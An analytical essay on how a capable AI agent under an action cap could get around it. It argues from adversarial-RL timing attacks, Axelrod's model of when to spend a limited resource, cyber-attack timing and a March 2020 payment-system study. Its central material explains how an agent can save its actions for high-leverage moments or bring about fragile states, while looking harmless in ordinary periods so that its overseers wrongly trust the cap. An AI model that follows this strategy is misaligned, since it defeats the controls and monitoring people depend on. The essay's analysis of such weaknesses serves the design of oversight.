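# How a capable AI agent limited to small actions could choose the moments when they matter most

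## What an action cap limits and what it leaves to the agent

An action cap limits the size, rate or total number of an agent's actions, regardless of the state of the world. Such caps are easy to state and check. They rely on small actions having small effects, so that a limited number of them has a limited effect. This holds on average, but it can fail badly when the agent chooses when to act, because the same small action may do almost nothing on most days and a great deal on a few. Examples are days when there is a bank panic or when a market is thin (has so few standing orders that a modest trade moves the price a long way). The failure is worse the more the effect of a small action varies and the better the agent can predict that variation.

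Everyday rules include all the main kinds of cap. A bank card that pays up to a fixed sum without a PIN caps the size of each action. A forum that accepts one post an hour from each new member caps the rate. A town that issues each household ten visitor parking permits a year sets a cap on the total over a period, or an *action budget*. None of these rules depends on what is going on at the time, so a parking permit works the same on a quiet Tuesday in February as on the day of the street festival.

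Caps on size, rate and total number affect an agent's timing differently. If only the size of each action is capped, the agent can repeat the action. A rate cap prevents bunching, so a new forum member limited to one post an hour can't post a hundred times in the hour when a rumour is spreading. But an unused hour expires, so the member has no reason to hold back and may as well post every hour, which will include the important ones. A budget, which caps the total number of actions, rewards waiting. Each permit a household uses on an ordinary day leaves one fewer for the festival, so a sensible household saves them.

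Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes that an advanced AI agent take at most T consecutive actions before it has to consult a person. Sequences of length T would become acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of length T − 1 carry very low risk. Osogami leaves out the state of the world because people can count actions even when they can't define or observe the full state of an open-ended environment. He concedes that the acceptability of an action often depends on "when, where, and to whom" the agent applies it. He replies that a permitted sequence would have to be acceptable from any starting state that people normally encounter, and that the starting state may not matter much in practice, since some systems settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they begin. But he acknowledges that real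 environments rarely behave like that, so his reply doesn't settle how much the circumstances of an action weaken the cap.

### States, policies and leverage

In machine learning an *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, so far as it bears on what happens next. A *policy* is the agent's rule for getting from a state to an action, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result at each step. For a trading program, the state would include current prices, the orders waiting in the market and the program's own holdings; the actions are its orders; the reward might be its profit. Researchers usually put these pieces together in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action moves the world to a new state with some probability and yields some reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest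 expected total. (A version with a separate limit on expected cost is standard in work on safe learning.)

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses *affordances* to mean the scope of actions open to an agent, and calls an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. An action cap narrows an agent's affordances without changing its preferences.

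The *leverage* of a moment is the effect on the outcome per unit of action. (Borrowed money, the usual meaning of the word in finance, has nothing to do with it here.) Writing s for the state and L(s) for the leverage in that state,

effect = L(s) × action size.

If selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by one cent in a busy market and by fifty cents in a nearly empty one, leverage is fifty times higher in the nearly empty market. The formula makes effect proportional to size. This simplification is reasonable for actions that are small relative to what the system can absorb, but wrong near a tipping point, where an action half as large may have no effect.

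Even so, the formula shows what a budget guarantees. If the sizes of all the agent's actions add up to at most B, their total effect is at most B times the highest leverage the agent ever encounters. The regulator sets B, but nobody sets the highest leverage or, in most settings, knows what it is.

An agent can exploit this by choosing when to act, holding its actions until leverage is high. It can also choose its target, since on a single afternoon one share may trade heavily and another hardly at all. The arithmetic is the same for both, because a hundred targets on each of a hundred days give 10,000 opportunities from which to pick the best. The agent can also bring about a fragile state and then act in it. In that case the list of opportunities is no longer fixed, because earlier actions change the leverage of later ones.

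An early experiment on game-playing programs separates choosing when to act from bringing about a particular state. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) studied an adversary that makes small changes to the screen image a program receives, so that the program picks a bad move. In the table-tennis game Pong, a false image does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but the same sort of change just before the ball arrives makes the program miss. The adversary could make only a limited number of changes, so Lin and colleagues gave it a *threshold rule*, under which it waits to act until the stakes exceed a set level. Over five Atari games, it reduced the program's score as much as an adversary that interfered at every step, while acting a quarter as often. If damage adds up across attacks, each well-timed attack did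 about four times as much damage as the average attack by the adversary that interfered at every step.

Their other tactic was to use a series of false images to lure the program into a state the adversary had chosen in advance. This worked more than 70 per cent of the time. But it needs a false image at every step, so it uses up the limited actions it is supposed to make more effective. Luring is worthwhile only if the leverage gained at the end outweighs the actions used to get there.

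The sandpile model from physics shows how a fragile state can build up. Grains of sand drop one at a time onto the points of a network. A point with too many grains topples and sends them to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. All the grains are alike, yet one may do nothing and the next may set off a cascade across much of the network. *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (Noël, 2013) describes how slowly adding grains raises the chance of a large cascade, while cascades remove grains. A controller that knows the mechanism can change how often cascades happen, which affects how large they could plausibly become. Presumably a controller with bad intentions would hold off small cascades and let grains accumulate.

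### The argument

Here are the premises, stated separately because the argument needs all of them.

1. Leverage varies widely from one moment or target to another.
2. The agent can observe leverage before it acts, at least in part.
3. The agent may wait, and it keeps the actions that it has not used.
4. The agent's goal rewards the effect of its actions.

If all four hold, a capable agent will use its budget when leverage is high, and its total effect will be far larger than the budget multiplied by average leverage. The *gain from timing* is the effect of the actions at the chosen moments divided by the effect of the same actions at random moments.

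If every moment offers the same leverage, the gain from timing is exactly one. The cap then limits the agent's effect as much as it appears to, so cutting the budget by a tenth cuts the effect by a tenth.

If leverage varies but the agent can't detect it, the agent is back to choosing its moments at random. It will sometimes hit a fragile moment by luck, but its expected effect will be average. The worst case is still bad, though no more likely than with a careless agent. The premise that an agent can detect leverage deserves the most scepticism, since panics and controversies are notoriously hard to predict. Programs have detected it in simulated games, at least. The adversary in Pong judged that a move mattered when the output of the victim's own network strongly favoured that move over another.

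Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, needed far fewer interventions because their adversary looked further ahead. In a car-racing simulator, it predicted the next few states, calculated how far each possible attack would push the car from the middle of the road, and attacked only when the predicted deviation was large. In one run it passed up step 36 and attacked at step 64. One attacked step was enough in that simulator, and two were enough in Pong and in Breakout, another Atari game. The researchers also trained a second kind of adversary, with no built-in knowledge of the task, to find the critical moments itself. It needed fewer than five steps in each of four simulated movement tasks. These adversaries had advantages that are rare outside simulations. A simulator can run the same situation thousands of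 times, but nobody can rehearse a particular bank run. The first adversary also knew its victim's policy.

Foresight helps an agent choose its moments only if it can wait. Someone who must use one permit each week or lose it can't save ten for a festival. Whether waiting uses up the limit depends on what counts as an action. Osogami suggests, as one option, that only actions with tangible effects outside the agent should count, and that internal reasoning steps need not. Under that option, an agent can wait and think indefinitely without using up any of its limit.

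A learning system can learn by itself to wait for the moments when acting is most useful. *Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that first decides whether to act and then, if so, how. Each action carries a deduction from its reward, so it acts only when the expected return after that deduction is at least as good as the expected return from doing nothing. In one test, the learner drove a car along a single lane with three zones, each with a heavier penalty for driving too slowly than the one before. Each use of the accelerator also reduced its reward by a fixed amount. As the researchers increased that amount, the learner saved its acceleration for the zones with the highest penalties. For a strict limit on the number of actions, they add the number remaining to the state so that the policy can take it into account. The paper's examples concern saving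 fuel, transaction fees and wear on machinery, not evading a safety measure, but they produce the same habit of waiting.

The premise about goals matters because an agent has reason to time its actions for effect only if it cares about the outcome. A program that earns a fixed reward for each customer query it answers has no reason to save its answers for the day when they would most affect a share price, but it would if its reward depended on that price. An agent can have such a reason without malice, and even when its objective looks harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concerns agents that maximise a proxy reward, a simplified stand-in for what people actually want. Its main result is that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about people's real preferences. A companion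 result is that the same sort of agent can do better than the status quo if its capabilities are constrained tightly enough. This partly supports action caps, but whether a cap is tight enough depends on how much the remaining actions can do, and therefore on leverage.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that a year contains 10,000 moments when an agent could take a small action of size one, and that leverage across these moments follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 1.5. The share of moments with leverage above x is then x^(−1.5). About 35 per cent of moments have leverage above 2, about 3 per cent above 10, and one in a thousand above 100. The average leverage is 3.

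To find the size of the i-th largest value, set the share of moments above x equal to i/10,000 and solve:

x^(−1.5) = i/10,000, so x = (10,000/i)^(2/3).

The highest leverage of the year is then about 464, the tenth highest is 100 and the hundredth highest is about 21.5. An agent that takes 100 actions at random moments has a total effect of about 300. An agent that takes them at the 100 moments with the highest leverage has a total effect of about 5,340, so the gain from timing is a factor of nearly 18.

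If the budget is cut by 90 per cent, to ten actions, they yield 30 at random moments and about 1,910 at the best ten. The agent that chooses its moments therefore loses only about 64 per cent of its effect, and it still does six times as much as the random agent did with a hundred actions. The gain from timing rises from a factor of 18 to about 64, because the agent uses its smaller budget only at the most extreme moments, where timing makes the greatest difference.

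All of this comes from the shape of the distribution. Two other distributions have the same average, but very high values are much rarer in the exponential one (the highest of the 10,000 is about 28), and the one in the third row of the table has no variation at all.

| Leverage, mean 3 | 100 random actions | Best 100 | 10 random actions | Best 10 | Effect lost at the best moments when the budget falls from 100 to 10 |
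|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 300 | 5,340 | 30 | 1,910 | 64% |
| Exponential | 300 | 1,670 | 30 | 230 | 86% |
| Constant | 300 | 300 | 30 | 30 | 90% |

When leverage is exponentially distributed, timing still helps the agent a good deal, but tightening the cap works nearly as well as one would naively expect. A small budget remains dangerous when the distribution has a heavy tail, with a handful of moments that carry enormous leverage.

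The "best" columns are an upper limit because they assume an agent that ranks all 10,000 moments in hindsight. A real agent has to decide at each moment whether to act without knowing which moments will come later in the year, a problem that the political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled. It may also judge the moments imprecisely. Suppose it can tell only whether a moment belongs to the top tenth, and picks at random within that group. Its hundred actions then yield about 1,280, still four times the random total. But ten actions yield 128, so cutting the number of actions by 90 per cent again cuts the effect by 90 per cent. A rough sense of danger is enough to gain from timing, but to achieve a lot with very few actions, the agent must tell the very worst moments from the merely bad ones.

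A smaller caveat, in the other direction, is that the formula gives typical sizes for the top values, which vary widely between heavy-tailed samples. Averaged over many imaginary years, the totals would be higher, at about 6,460 for the best hundred moments and about 2,970 for the best ten, because a few years contain one gigantic value.

Heavy tails are common, and an exponent of 1.5 is in the middle of the usual range for power laws, the family to which the Pareto distribution belongs. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts human height, where the tallest man on record was about 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, with the populations of American towns, which follow a power law and where the ratio of largest to smallest is at least 150,000. The literature usually reports the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher than the exponent in the example,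 so 1.5 here corresponds to 2.5 there. According to *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), the density exponent typically lies between 2 and 3. The paper also warns that people claim power laws too readily. It tested 24 real data sets that were supposed to follow power laws, and some failed.

More recent figures point to heavier tails. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) compares 64 published data sets and, after setting aside 12 outliers with steep slopes, finds an average density exponent of 1.99. With an exponent of 2 and everything else in the example unchanged, cutting the budget from a hundred actions to ten would reduce the well-timed agent's effect by only about 44 per cent. Individual estimates are unreliable, however. The four exponents the paper lists for the number of customers who lose electricity in a blackout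 range from 1.35 to 2.30.

These data also don't establish the premise, because they record the sizes of events such as blackouts, earthquakes and solar flares, not the leverage of whatever triggered them. A large blackout may have had a large cause. Learning about leverage requires cases with a small trigger of known size, preferably alongside cases in which a similar trigger did nothing. The sandpile supplies such cases by construction, but in the real world they have to be looked for one at a time.

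### Random failure and hostile choice

The difference between the random columns of the table and the best ones is an old theme in computer security. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham asked why people so often get cryptographic protocols wrong. These protocols, which computers use to establish who they are talking to, are perhaps two to five messages long. Yet one published protocol had a serious flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had helped to design, had one that went unnoticed for seventeen. Anderson and Needham attribute the difficulty to an opponent who controls the network, so that the programmer has to cope with a machine whose answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call this machine Satan's computer and contrast it with the more familiar Murphy's computer, but they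 say little about how the two differ.

In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier distinguishes Murphy's computer, which suffers random errors and mistakes, from Satan's computer, where an intelligent adversary repeatedly tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

Two of Anderson and Needham's examples depend on timing. In one protocol, a computer asks a trusted server to confirm a user's identity, and the only link between the question and the server's reply is that the reply arrives shortly afterwards. An attacker who logs on at about the same time as the real user can swap the two replies and get in under her name. A random fault would almost never produce that swap at that moment. In the other protocol, the server puts a fresh timestamp on an encryption key whenever it passes the key along. An eavesdropper can therefore keep the key valid long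 after it should have expired by repeatedly sending it back, in messages that each look routine, until he gets a chance to steal one of the users' smartcards.

In the worked example, Murphy's random failures have average leverage, while Satan, the adversary, picks the moments with the most. An agent with a goal would also end up acting at those moments if its reward grows with its effect, even if it isn't hostile. Testing at random moments measures what random failures would do, so it can miss what such an agent would do. A tester who tries the invented system at 100 random moments has about a 90 per cent chance of missing all ten of its most fragile ones.

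## Axelrod's model of when to use a limited resource

An agent that saves its actions has to decide, at each good opportunity, whether to act or wait for a better one. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied this choice for governments, which can surprise opponents with double agents, spies, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard operating procedures. Using one of these resources usually risks revealing it, so Axelrod asked when a government should take that risk and when it should save the resource for an event that may matter more.

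Axelrod's examples come largely from wartime intelligence. In the Second World War the British ran captured German spies as double agents, and each big lie the agents told could have exposed them. The British also read German signals through the Ultra codebreaking programme, and they risked alerting the Germans whenever they acted on what they read. One historian claimed that Britain let German bombers destroy Coventry in 1940 to protect Ultra, though Axelrod notes that two others dispute this. He also cites Eli Cohen, an Israeli spy in Damascus, and the surprise attack on Israel in October 1973.

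Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game. The payoffs he reports fit a game in which a player rolls a die, then either stops and collects twice the number shown, in dollars, or pays the number shown and rolls again. A player who always stops at the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises this to $8.25, the most that any rule achieves. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays for too many rolls. So it's rational to wait for high stakes, but only up to a point. The best policy in Axelrod's general model is also a threshold rule.

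### Deriving the threshold

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied the idea to computer attacks. Their resource is a means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's system. It may rely on zero-day exploits, which take advantage of software flaws that nobody has yet reported. In each period the holder knows the current stakes, s, meaning what it would gain by using the resource now. It doesn't know the future stakes, only how likely each level is. The model has three other inputs:

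- S, or Stealth, is the probability that the resource will still work next period if the holder uses it now.
- P, or Persistence, is the probability that it will still work next period if the holder doesn't use it.
- w is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of gain a period later.

Let V be the value of holding a working resource before the period's stakes are known. Using the resource brings in s, plus a chance S of still having something worth V next period, for a total of s + wSV. Waiting yields wPV. The holder takes the larger of the two, so averaging over the possible stakes gives

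V = E[max(s + wSV, wPV)].

Use is better when s + wSV exceeds wPV, which means when

s > w(P − S)V.

The right-hand side is the future value that the holder expects to lose by using the resource now. It is the same in every period, which is why one threshold is enough. Axelrod and Iliev write the same model in terms of a threshold T and the average gain G(T) when stakes reach it. Writing p for the probability that stakes reach T, their solution is

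V = p G(T) / [(1 − wP) + p w(P − S)],

and the best T is the one that makes V largest.

In one example, the roll of a die sets the stakes, the discount factor is 0.9 and Stealth (S) is half of Persistence (P). When P is 0.1, the holder does best by using the resource at once, whatever the roll, and V is 3.66. When P is 1, it should wait for a four or better, and V is 7.69. The inequality gives the same threshold, since 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 7.69 is about 3.5 and four is the lowest roll above that. Raising S from 0.1 to 0.8 with P fixed at 0.8 lowers the best threshold from three to one. At that point the resource is as likely to survive being used as being saved, so the holder has no reason to wait.

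How much the stakes vary also matters. If they never change, as is the case for a criminal who sells stolen credit card numbers, the holder should use the resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes set by a die with faces of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P at 1 and S at 0.5, the holder should wait for a 16 or 32, whereas with an ordinary die it should use the resource on a 4, 5 or 6.

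An action budget raises the threshold in both ways. The agent can't recover a spent action, so S is 0, and an unspent one remains available until the period ends, so P is 1 until then.

### The four cases and the criticism

The first of Axelrod and Iliev's four historical cases is Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. They judge that it had low Persistence, because it needed four zero-day exploits to keep working, and good Stealth, because it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, since delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a weapon. In their model, all three factors favour immediate use, and the attackers apparently used the worm promptly.

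The second case is an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Such poor Stealth would normally favour waiting, but they suggest that Iran urgently wanted to show that it wasn't passive after Stuxnet. The third case is long-running espionage that they attribute to the Chinese army, though China denies it. They think China didn't save its methods for a more important occasion because it expected either that the methods would go out of date or that some targets wouldn't notice them.

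Axelrod and Iliev's fourth case is a trade embargo rather than a cyber attack. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China halted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's rare earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China couldn't make the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for much higher stakes, because its hold on the market would probably have lasted for years if China hadn't used it.

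These cases illustrate the model's terms well but hardly test it. Eerke Boiten, writing on a University of Kent blog, found the concepts useful but complained that the variables never get values in the case studies and that some of them can't be measured. Persistence is hard to estimate for Stuxnet, for example. The paper cites, as one benchmark, a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. If Stuxnet's four exploits had been equally safe, and independent of one another, the probability that all four would survive a year would have been at least 93 per cent. That would make Stuxnet's Persistence high, whereas the paper treats it as low. The browser figure may be a poor guide to Stuxnet, but it isn't clear what a better estimate would be. In the Aramco and espionage cases, Axelrod and Iliev infer the stakes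 or the Persistence partly from the timing they want to explain.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, also object that the stakes are defined too vaguely to be useful, and that every situation seems to have high stakes in a polarised political setting. They criticise the model for leaving out losses after an attack, such as the diplomatic damage when Germany learned that its chancellor's phone had been tapped. Their own model subtracts such losses from gains. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the best choice is to attack either at once or never.

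They also let the gains drift up and down at random. In 10,000 simulated runs of ten periods, the best time to attack was usually the last period when the movements were small, and around the first when they were ten times as large. They picked the best period in each run after seeing the whole run, so these results depend on hindsight. When they returned to the four cases, they had to choose the values of P and S themselves. For Stuxnet they chose 0.2 and 0.8. Immediate use was then always best if gains varied little, but only about 35 per cent of the time if gains varied more. They agree that China acted too soon over rare earths, but this agreement adds little because nobody measured the inputs to either model.

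### Why a quiet record is weak evidence

The case for waiting is strongest when high stakes are rare and very high. Suppose that the stakes are 1 in 99 per cent of periods and 100 in the remaining 1 per cent. The holder has one use (S = 0), the resource doesn't decay (P = 1), and w is 0.99. A holder that acts immediately gains 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 on average. If it waits for stakes of 100, then

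V = (0.01 × 100) / (0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 1 / 0.0199, or about 50.3.

Waiting is worth 25 times as much. The threshold is 0.99 × 50.3, or about 49.7, so the holder ignores every ordinary period.

An observer who watches this holder for 200 periods has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 200) of never seeing it act. If the observer began by thinking it equally likely that the holder was waiting for high stakes or would never use the resource, 200 quiet periods lower the probability that it is waiting from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. Inaction is therefore some evidence that the holder will never use the resource.

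But the quiet record counts as evidence only because 200 periods would probably have included a high-stakes one. Both kinds of holder do nothing in an ordinary period, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching one. If the observer knows that all 200 periods were ordinary, the probability stays at 50 per cent, as it would after 2,000 more. If stakes of 100 come only once in a thousand periods, waiting is still the best policy, but the same 200 quiet periods lower the observer's estimate only to 45 per cent. An agent's record in ordinary periods therefore shows how it behaves in ordinary periods, and the observer needs to know how many high-stakes periods the record includes before concluding anything about how the agent behaves in those.

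Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders that a potential attacker may be waiting, so it is a mistake to judge their vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod said in a University of Michigan news release by Moore that people might yet use cyber attacks on a much larger scale than anyone had seen.

Axelrod had already warned in his 1979 paper that leaders may become overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. In the example, someone who predicts "no use" every period is right 99 times in 100, and so has every reason to trust the method until it fails in the one period that matters. A double agent creates the same overconfidence deliberately, by sending accurate reports until the stakes justify a lie. Axelrod adds that better technology for observing opponents may increase the potential for surprise, presumably because more data on routine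 behaviour makes observers more confident without helping them predict the exceptions.

### Several uses and a deadline

An action budget usually allows more than one action and runs out on a fixed date. The value equation extends to this case. Let Vₙ(t) be the value of having n actions left with t periods to go, and suppose that the agent can take at most one action per period. Acting yields s + wVₙ₋₁(t − 1), and waiting yields wVₙ(t − 1). The agent should act when

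s > w[Vₙ(t − 1) − Vₙ₋₁(t − 1)].

The bracket is the extra value of having one more action for the remaining periods, which economists call its shadow price. An agent with many actions left gains little from one more, so its threshold is low, but the threshold rises as its actions run out. The threshold falls as the deadline approaches, because there are fewer chances for higher stakes to come up. In the final period, an unused action is worth nothing, so the agent acts on any stakes above zero.

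The ordinary die shows both effects. The table gives the lowest roll worth taking when there is no discounting.

| Rolls left, including this one | One action left | Two actions left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | any |
| 1 | any | any |

Working backward from the last roll verifies these thresholds. With one roll left, an action is worth the average roll, 3.5, so with two left the agent should accept a four and refuse a three. Having two rolls left is therefore worth 4.25 on average, which means that with three left the agent should refuse a four as well.

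The pattern is more extreme when high stakes are rare. Take the earlier stakes of 1 and 100, with five actions, a hundred periods and no discounting. The agent saves its actions for stakes of 100 until it has only as many periods left as actions, and then it uses one in every remaining period. In about 37 per cent of such cases, no high-stakes moment comes in the hundred periods, and the record shows five harmless actions in the last five. An observer who took these as typical would be even more misled than by a record with no actions, since the agent would appear to have used all its actions and done no harm.

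### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that the holder knows how often high stakes occur. Nobody knows this exactly for wars or panics, but deciding whether to wait requires a much less precise estimate than calculating the value of waiting. In the example with one use, waiting still beats acting on stakes of 1 if the chance of stakes of 100 is only about one in 9,800 per period, nearly a hundred times lower than assumed. In the example with the ordinary die, a slightly wrong threshold also loses little. With P at 0.8 and S at 0.4, the best threshold of three gives a value of 5.77, and every threshold from one to four gives at least 5.4. But the holder must recognise high stakes when they arrive, or it gains nothing by waiting.

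Patience also has a limited effect on the decision. When S is 0, the discount factor w and Persistence P matter only through their product, wP, and in the example the holder waits as long as wP is above about 0.503. With w at 0.9, the resource is worth only 9.2 to the holder, compared with 50.3 before, yet the holder still waits through every ordinary period. Axelrod points out that, for states, a constant yearly risk of discovery means a larger risk per event in peacetime, when important events are far apart. A state that expects a long peace may therefore do better to use the resource early, for example to influence what weapons its opponent buys. He also assumes that the holder cares only about the average result. A holder that dislikes risk, or lacks the means to maintain the resource, might use it when less is at stake.

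A bigger problem is that the model treats each period's stakes as independent of the last. Paulson and Griffin object that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, and Axelrod had already noted in 1979 that the best rule need not be a threshold rule in a broader class of models built on Markov processes. For example, suppose one dispute has stakes of 5 and will stay at that level for good, while another has stakes of 10 and will certainly reach 100 in the next period. A holder with one use and w at 0.99 should act at once in the first dispute, since it has nothing better to wait for, and should wait in the second. A threshold rule that acts at stakes of 5 would also act at 10, so it would use the resource too early in the second dispute.

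This also weakens the evidence from high-stakes moments. When stakes are independent, an observer who sees the holder pass up a moment above its threshold can conclude that the holder isn't waiting for such moments. That conclusion doesn't follow in a crisis that is still getting worse, because the holder may be waiting for the peak.

Axelrod's model also assumes that the attacker can't influence the stakes. This fits an attacker who waits for a financial crisis, but one who can help cause the crisis may not have to wait long.

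The model also has no opponent who expects the holder to wait. Axelrod and Iliev call for a version in which both sides choose. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) later presented a game in which the target also chooses, depending on whether it can identify the attacker and has a workable punishment. A target that can punish lowers the attacker's gain, but it has to do so at the right moments. In the example with one use, halving the gain at high stakes, from 100 to 50, leaves the holder's policy unchanged. The holder would stop waiting only if the target cut that gain to about 2. Axelrod makes a similar point about treaties. If negotiators can keep the stakes roughly equal across the stages of a withdrawal, neither side has an occasion worth saving a surprise for.

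The target can also make waiting riskier. *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* (2026) models a defender who periodically rearranges its real systems and decoys, so that an attacker has to relearn which are which. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, this lowers Persistence. They expect a busy market in zero-day exploits to lower it too, because when more people search for flaws, someone is more likely to find a given one and sell it to the target. In either case, the holder has reason to act sooner and at lower stakes. In the example, once P falls below about 0.51, the holder uses the resource in the first period, when the stakes are almost certainly 1.

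## The US payment system in March 2020

An agent waiting for high stakes needs a time when the same act does much more damage than usual, and a financial panic is an obvious candidate. In *Cyber risk as systemic risk*, Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae (2016) imagine a country's cash machines failing for a few days. In 2016, this would have been costly and frustrating but no worse, because people would have seen that the failure was temporary. On 1 October 2008, about two weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, people everywhere were turning their bank balances into cash, and Britain and the eurozone were perhaps only hours from running out of it. The same failure then might have destroyed people's remaining confidence.

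Danielsson and colleagues nevertheless argue that cyber attacks are mostly not a systemic risk, meaning a risk of a financial crisis that harms the wider economy. They think the root cause of such crises is excessive risk-taking by financial institutions, and that an attack can at most trigger a crisis that is already close. To do so, an attacker must make the financial system fragile, be very lucky, or keep access to the target's systems while waiting years or decades for the right moment. They find that systemic crises occur about once every 42 years in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and think even this overstates the frequency.

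If a crisis has a 1 in 42 chance of arriving each year, an attacker would wait 42 years for one on average. Suppose the attacker's access has a 90 per cent chance of surviving from one year to the next (Persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's model). It then has only about a one in five chance of lasting until a crisis. With a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year, that rises to about 70 per cent. An attacker with access in several countries would have a shorter wait, but not in proportion to the number of countries, because crises tend to hit many countries at once.

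Danielsson and colleagues think that only the largest states could manage such an attack, and that these states might find it just as easy to cause a panic by threatening world trade or seizing foreign assets. Ros (2020) is only a little less sceptical. In *The making of a cyber crash*, a paper for the European Systemic Risk Board, he considers a systemic cyber event conceivable but thinks it would take several amplifying factors at once and a lack of effective countermeasures.

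This is a good reason to doubt that a cyber attack will cause the next financial crisis. It is a weaker reason to trust an action cap, because an agent can also gain from periods of stress that are much milder than a crisis and more frequent. Danielsson now puts more weight on the attacker's timing. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he points out that anyone can detect stress by watching volatility, funding costs and banks' use of central bank facilities, and that an attacker who can wait will attack when the damage is greatest. He also thinks that AI makes attacks cheaper and more powerful, which weakens the earlier assumption that only large states could carry them out. The European Systemic Risk Board rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026),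 a notice from Malta's financial regulator.

### How one stopped bank drains the others

*When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) estimates how much worse a disruption to US payments would have been during the panic of March 2020. The cash-machine example has no such estimate for 2008. The paper uses confidential records from Fedwire, the system run by the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) through which American banks make large payments to one another. In 2020 Fedwire handled more than 700,000 transfers a day, worth over $3 trillion. Five banks account for about half of the value, and many smaller banks don't deal directly with each other, so money moving between them usually passes through one of the big ones.

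For each day of 2020, Eisenbach and colleagues took the payments that banks had made and removed those sent by one of the top five banks, as if an attack had stopped it from paying anyone that day. The bank would still receive money, because Fedwire completes a payment as soon as the sender's request arrives, whether or not the recipient's computers work. It would therefore accumulate money that it couldn't pass on. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

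The other banks end the day with lower reserves (the money they hold at the Federal Reserve) than they really had. Eisenbach and colleagues call a bank *impaired* if its reserves fall below

r × (1 − 2σ₀/r₀),

where r is the bank's average reserves over the previous thirty days, and r₀ and σ₀ are the average and standard deviation of its reserves over the thirty days to 19 February 2020, when markets began to turn. The second term is the bank's normal cushion, two standard deviations, as a share of its average.

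Suppose a bank's reserves average $10 billion and normally vary by 10 per cent, so that its threshold is $8 billion. It ends one day with $9 billion, of which $1.5 billion came from the stopped bank. Without that payment it would have had $7.5 billion, so it counts as impaired, with a shortfall of $0.5 billion. An impaired bank hasn't failed, and it may be able to borrow the shortfall that evening. Nobody outside a bank knows how low it will let its reserves go, so the researchers inferred a limit from its past behaviour.

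In this baseline, the other banks keep paying as usual. In a second scenario, Eisenbach and colleagues assume that a bank stops paying for the rest of the day once the gap between what it has paid out and what it has received that day exceeds the largest gap it actually experienced in 2020. This *hoarding* only slightly increases the number of impaired banks, because each hoarder protects its own reserves while leaving others short of money. Some of those banks may then start hoarding too, and the main effect is that more payments are withheld. In March 2020, the payments that other banks would have withheld came close in value to those that the stopped bank itself failed to make.

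### How much the panic added

At the peak, on 3 March 2020, stopping one of the top five banks would have impaired about 60 per cent of the rest of the network, measured by the banks' share of payments. The average for the year was around 40 per cent. Eisenbach and colleagues therefore estimate that the impact in late February and early March was about 50 per cent higher than in the rest of 2020. That estimate seems to fit the peak better than the whole period, because elsewhere they report that about 45 per cent would have been impaired on the first day between late February and mid-March. With hoarding included, the value of forgone payments was nearly three times as high in March as outside it.

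Several changes in the payment system contributed. The volume of payments rose with the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the American stock market, which reached a record 82.69 that month. The daily correlation between the two was 0.72 over 2020 and 0.87 from February to April. The top five banks' share of payments rose by about three percentage points. Those banks' daily payments also rose from about four to almost six times their reserves, so they had less to fall back on if money failed to arrive. Banks began to send payments later in the day, a sign that they were waiting for incoming money before sending their own.

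Payment volume also rose with the VIX in monthly data going back to 1997, by about $70 billion a day for every ten points. If that rate held, a rise of 60 points would add $420 billion a day, or roughly a seventh of normal volume. Higher volume therefore can't explain most of a 50 per cent increase in impact. The rest presumably came from the greater concentration of payments and lower reserves.

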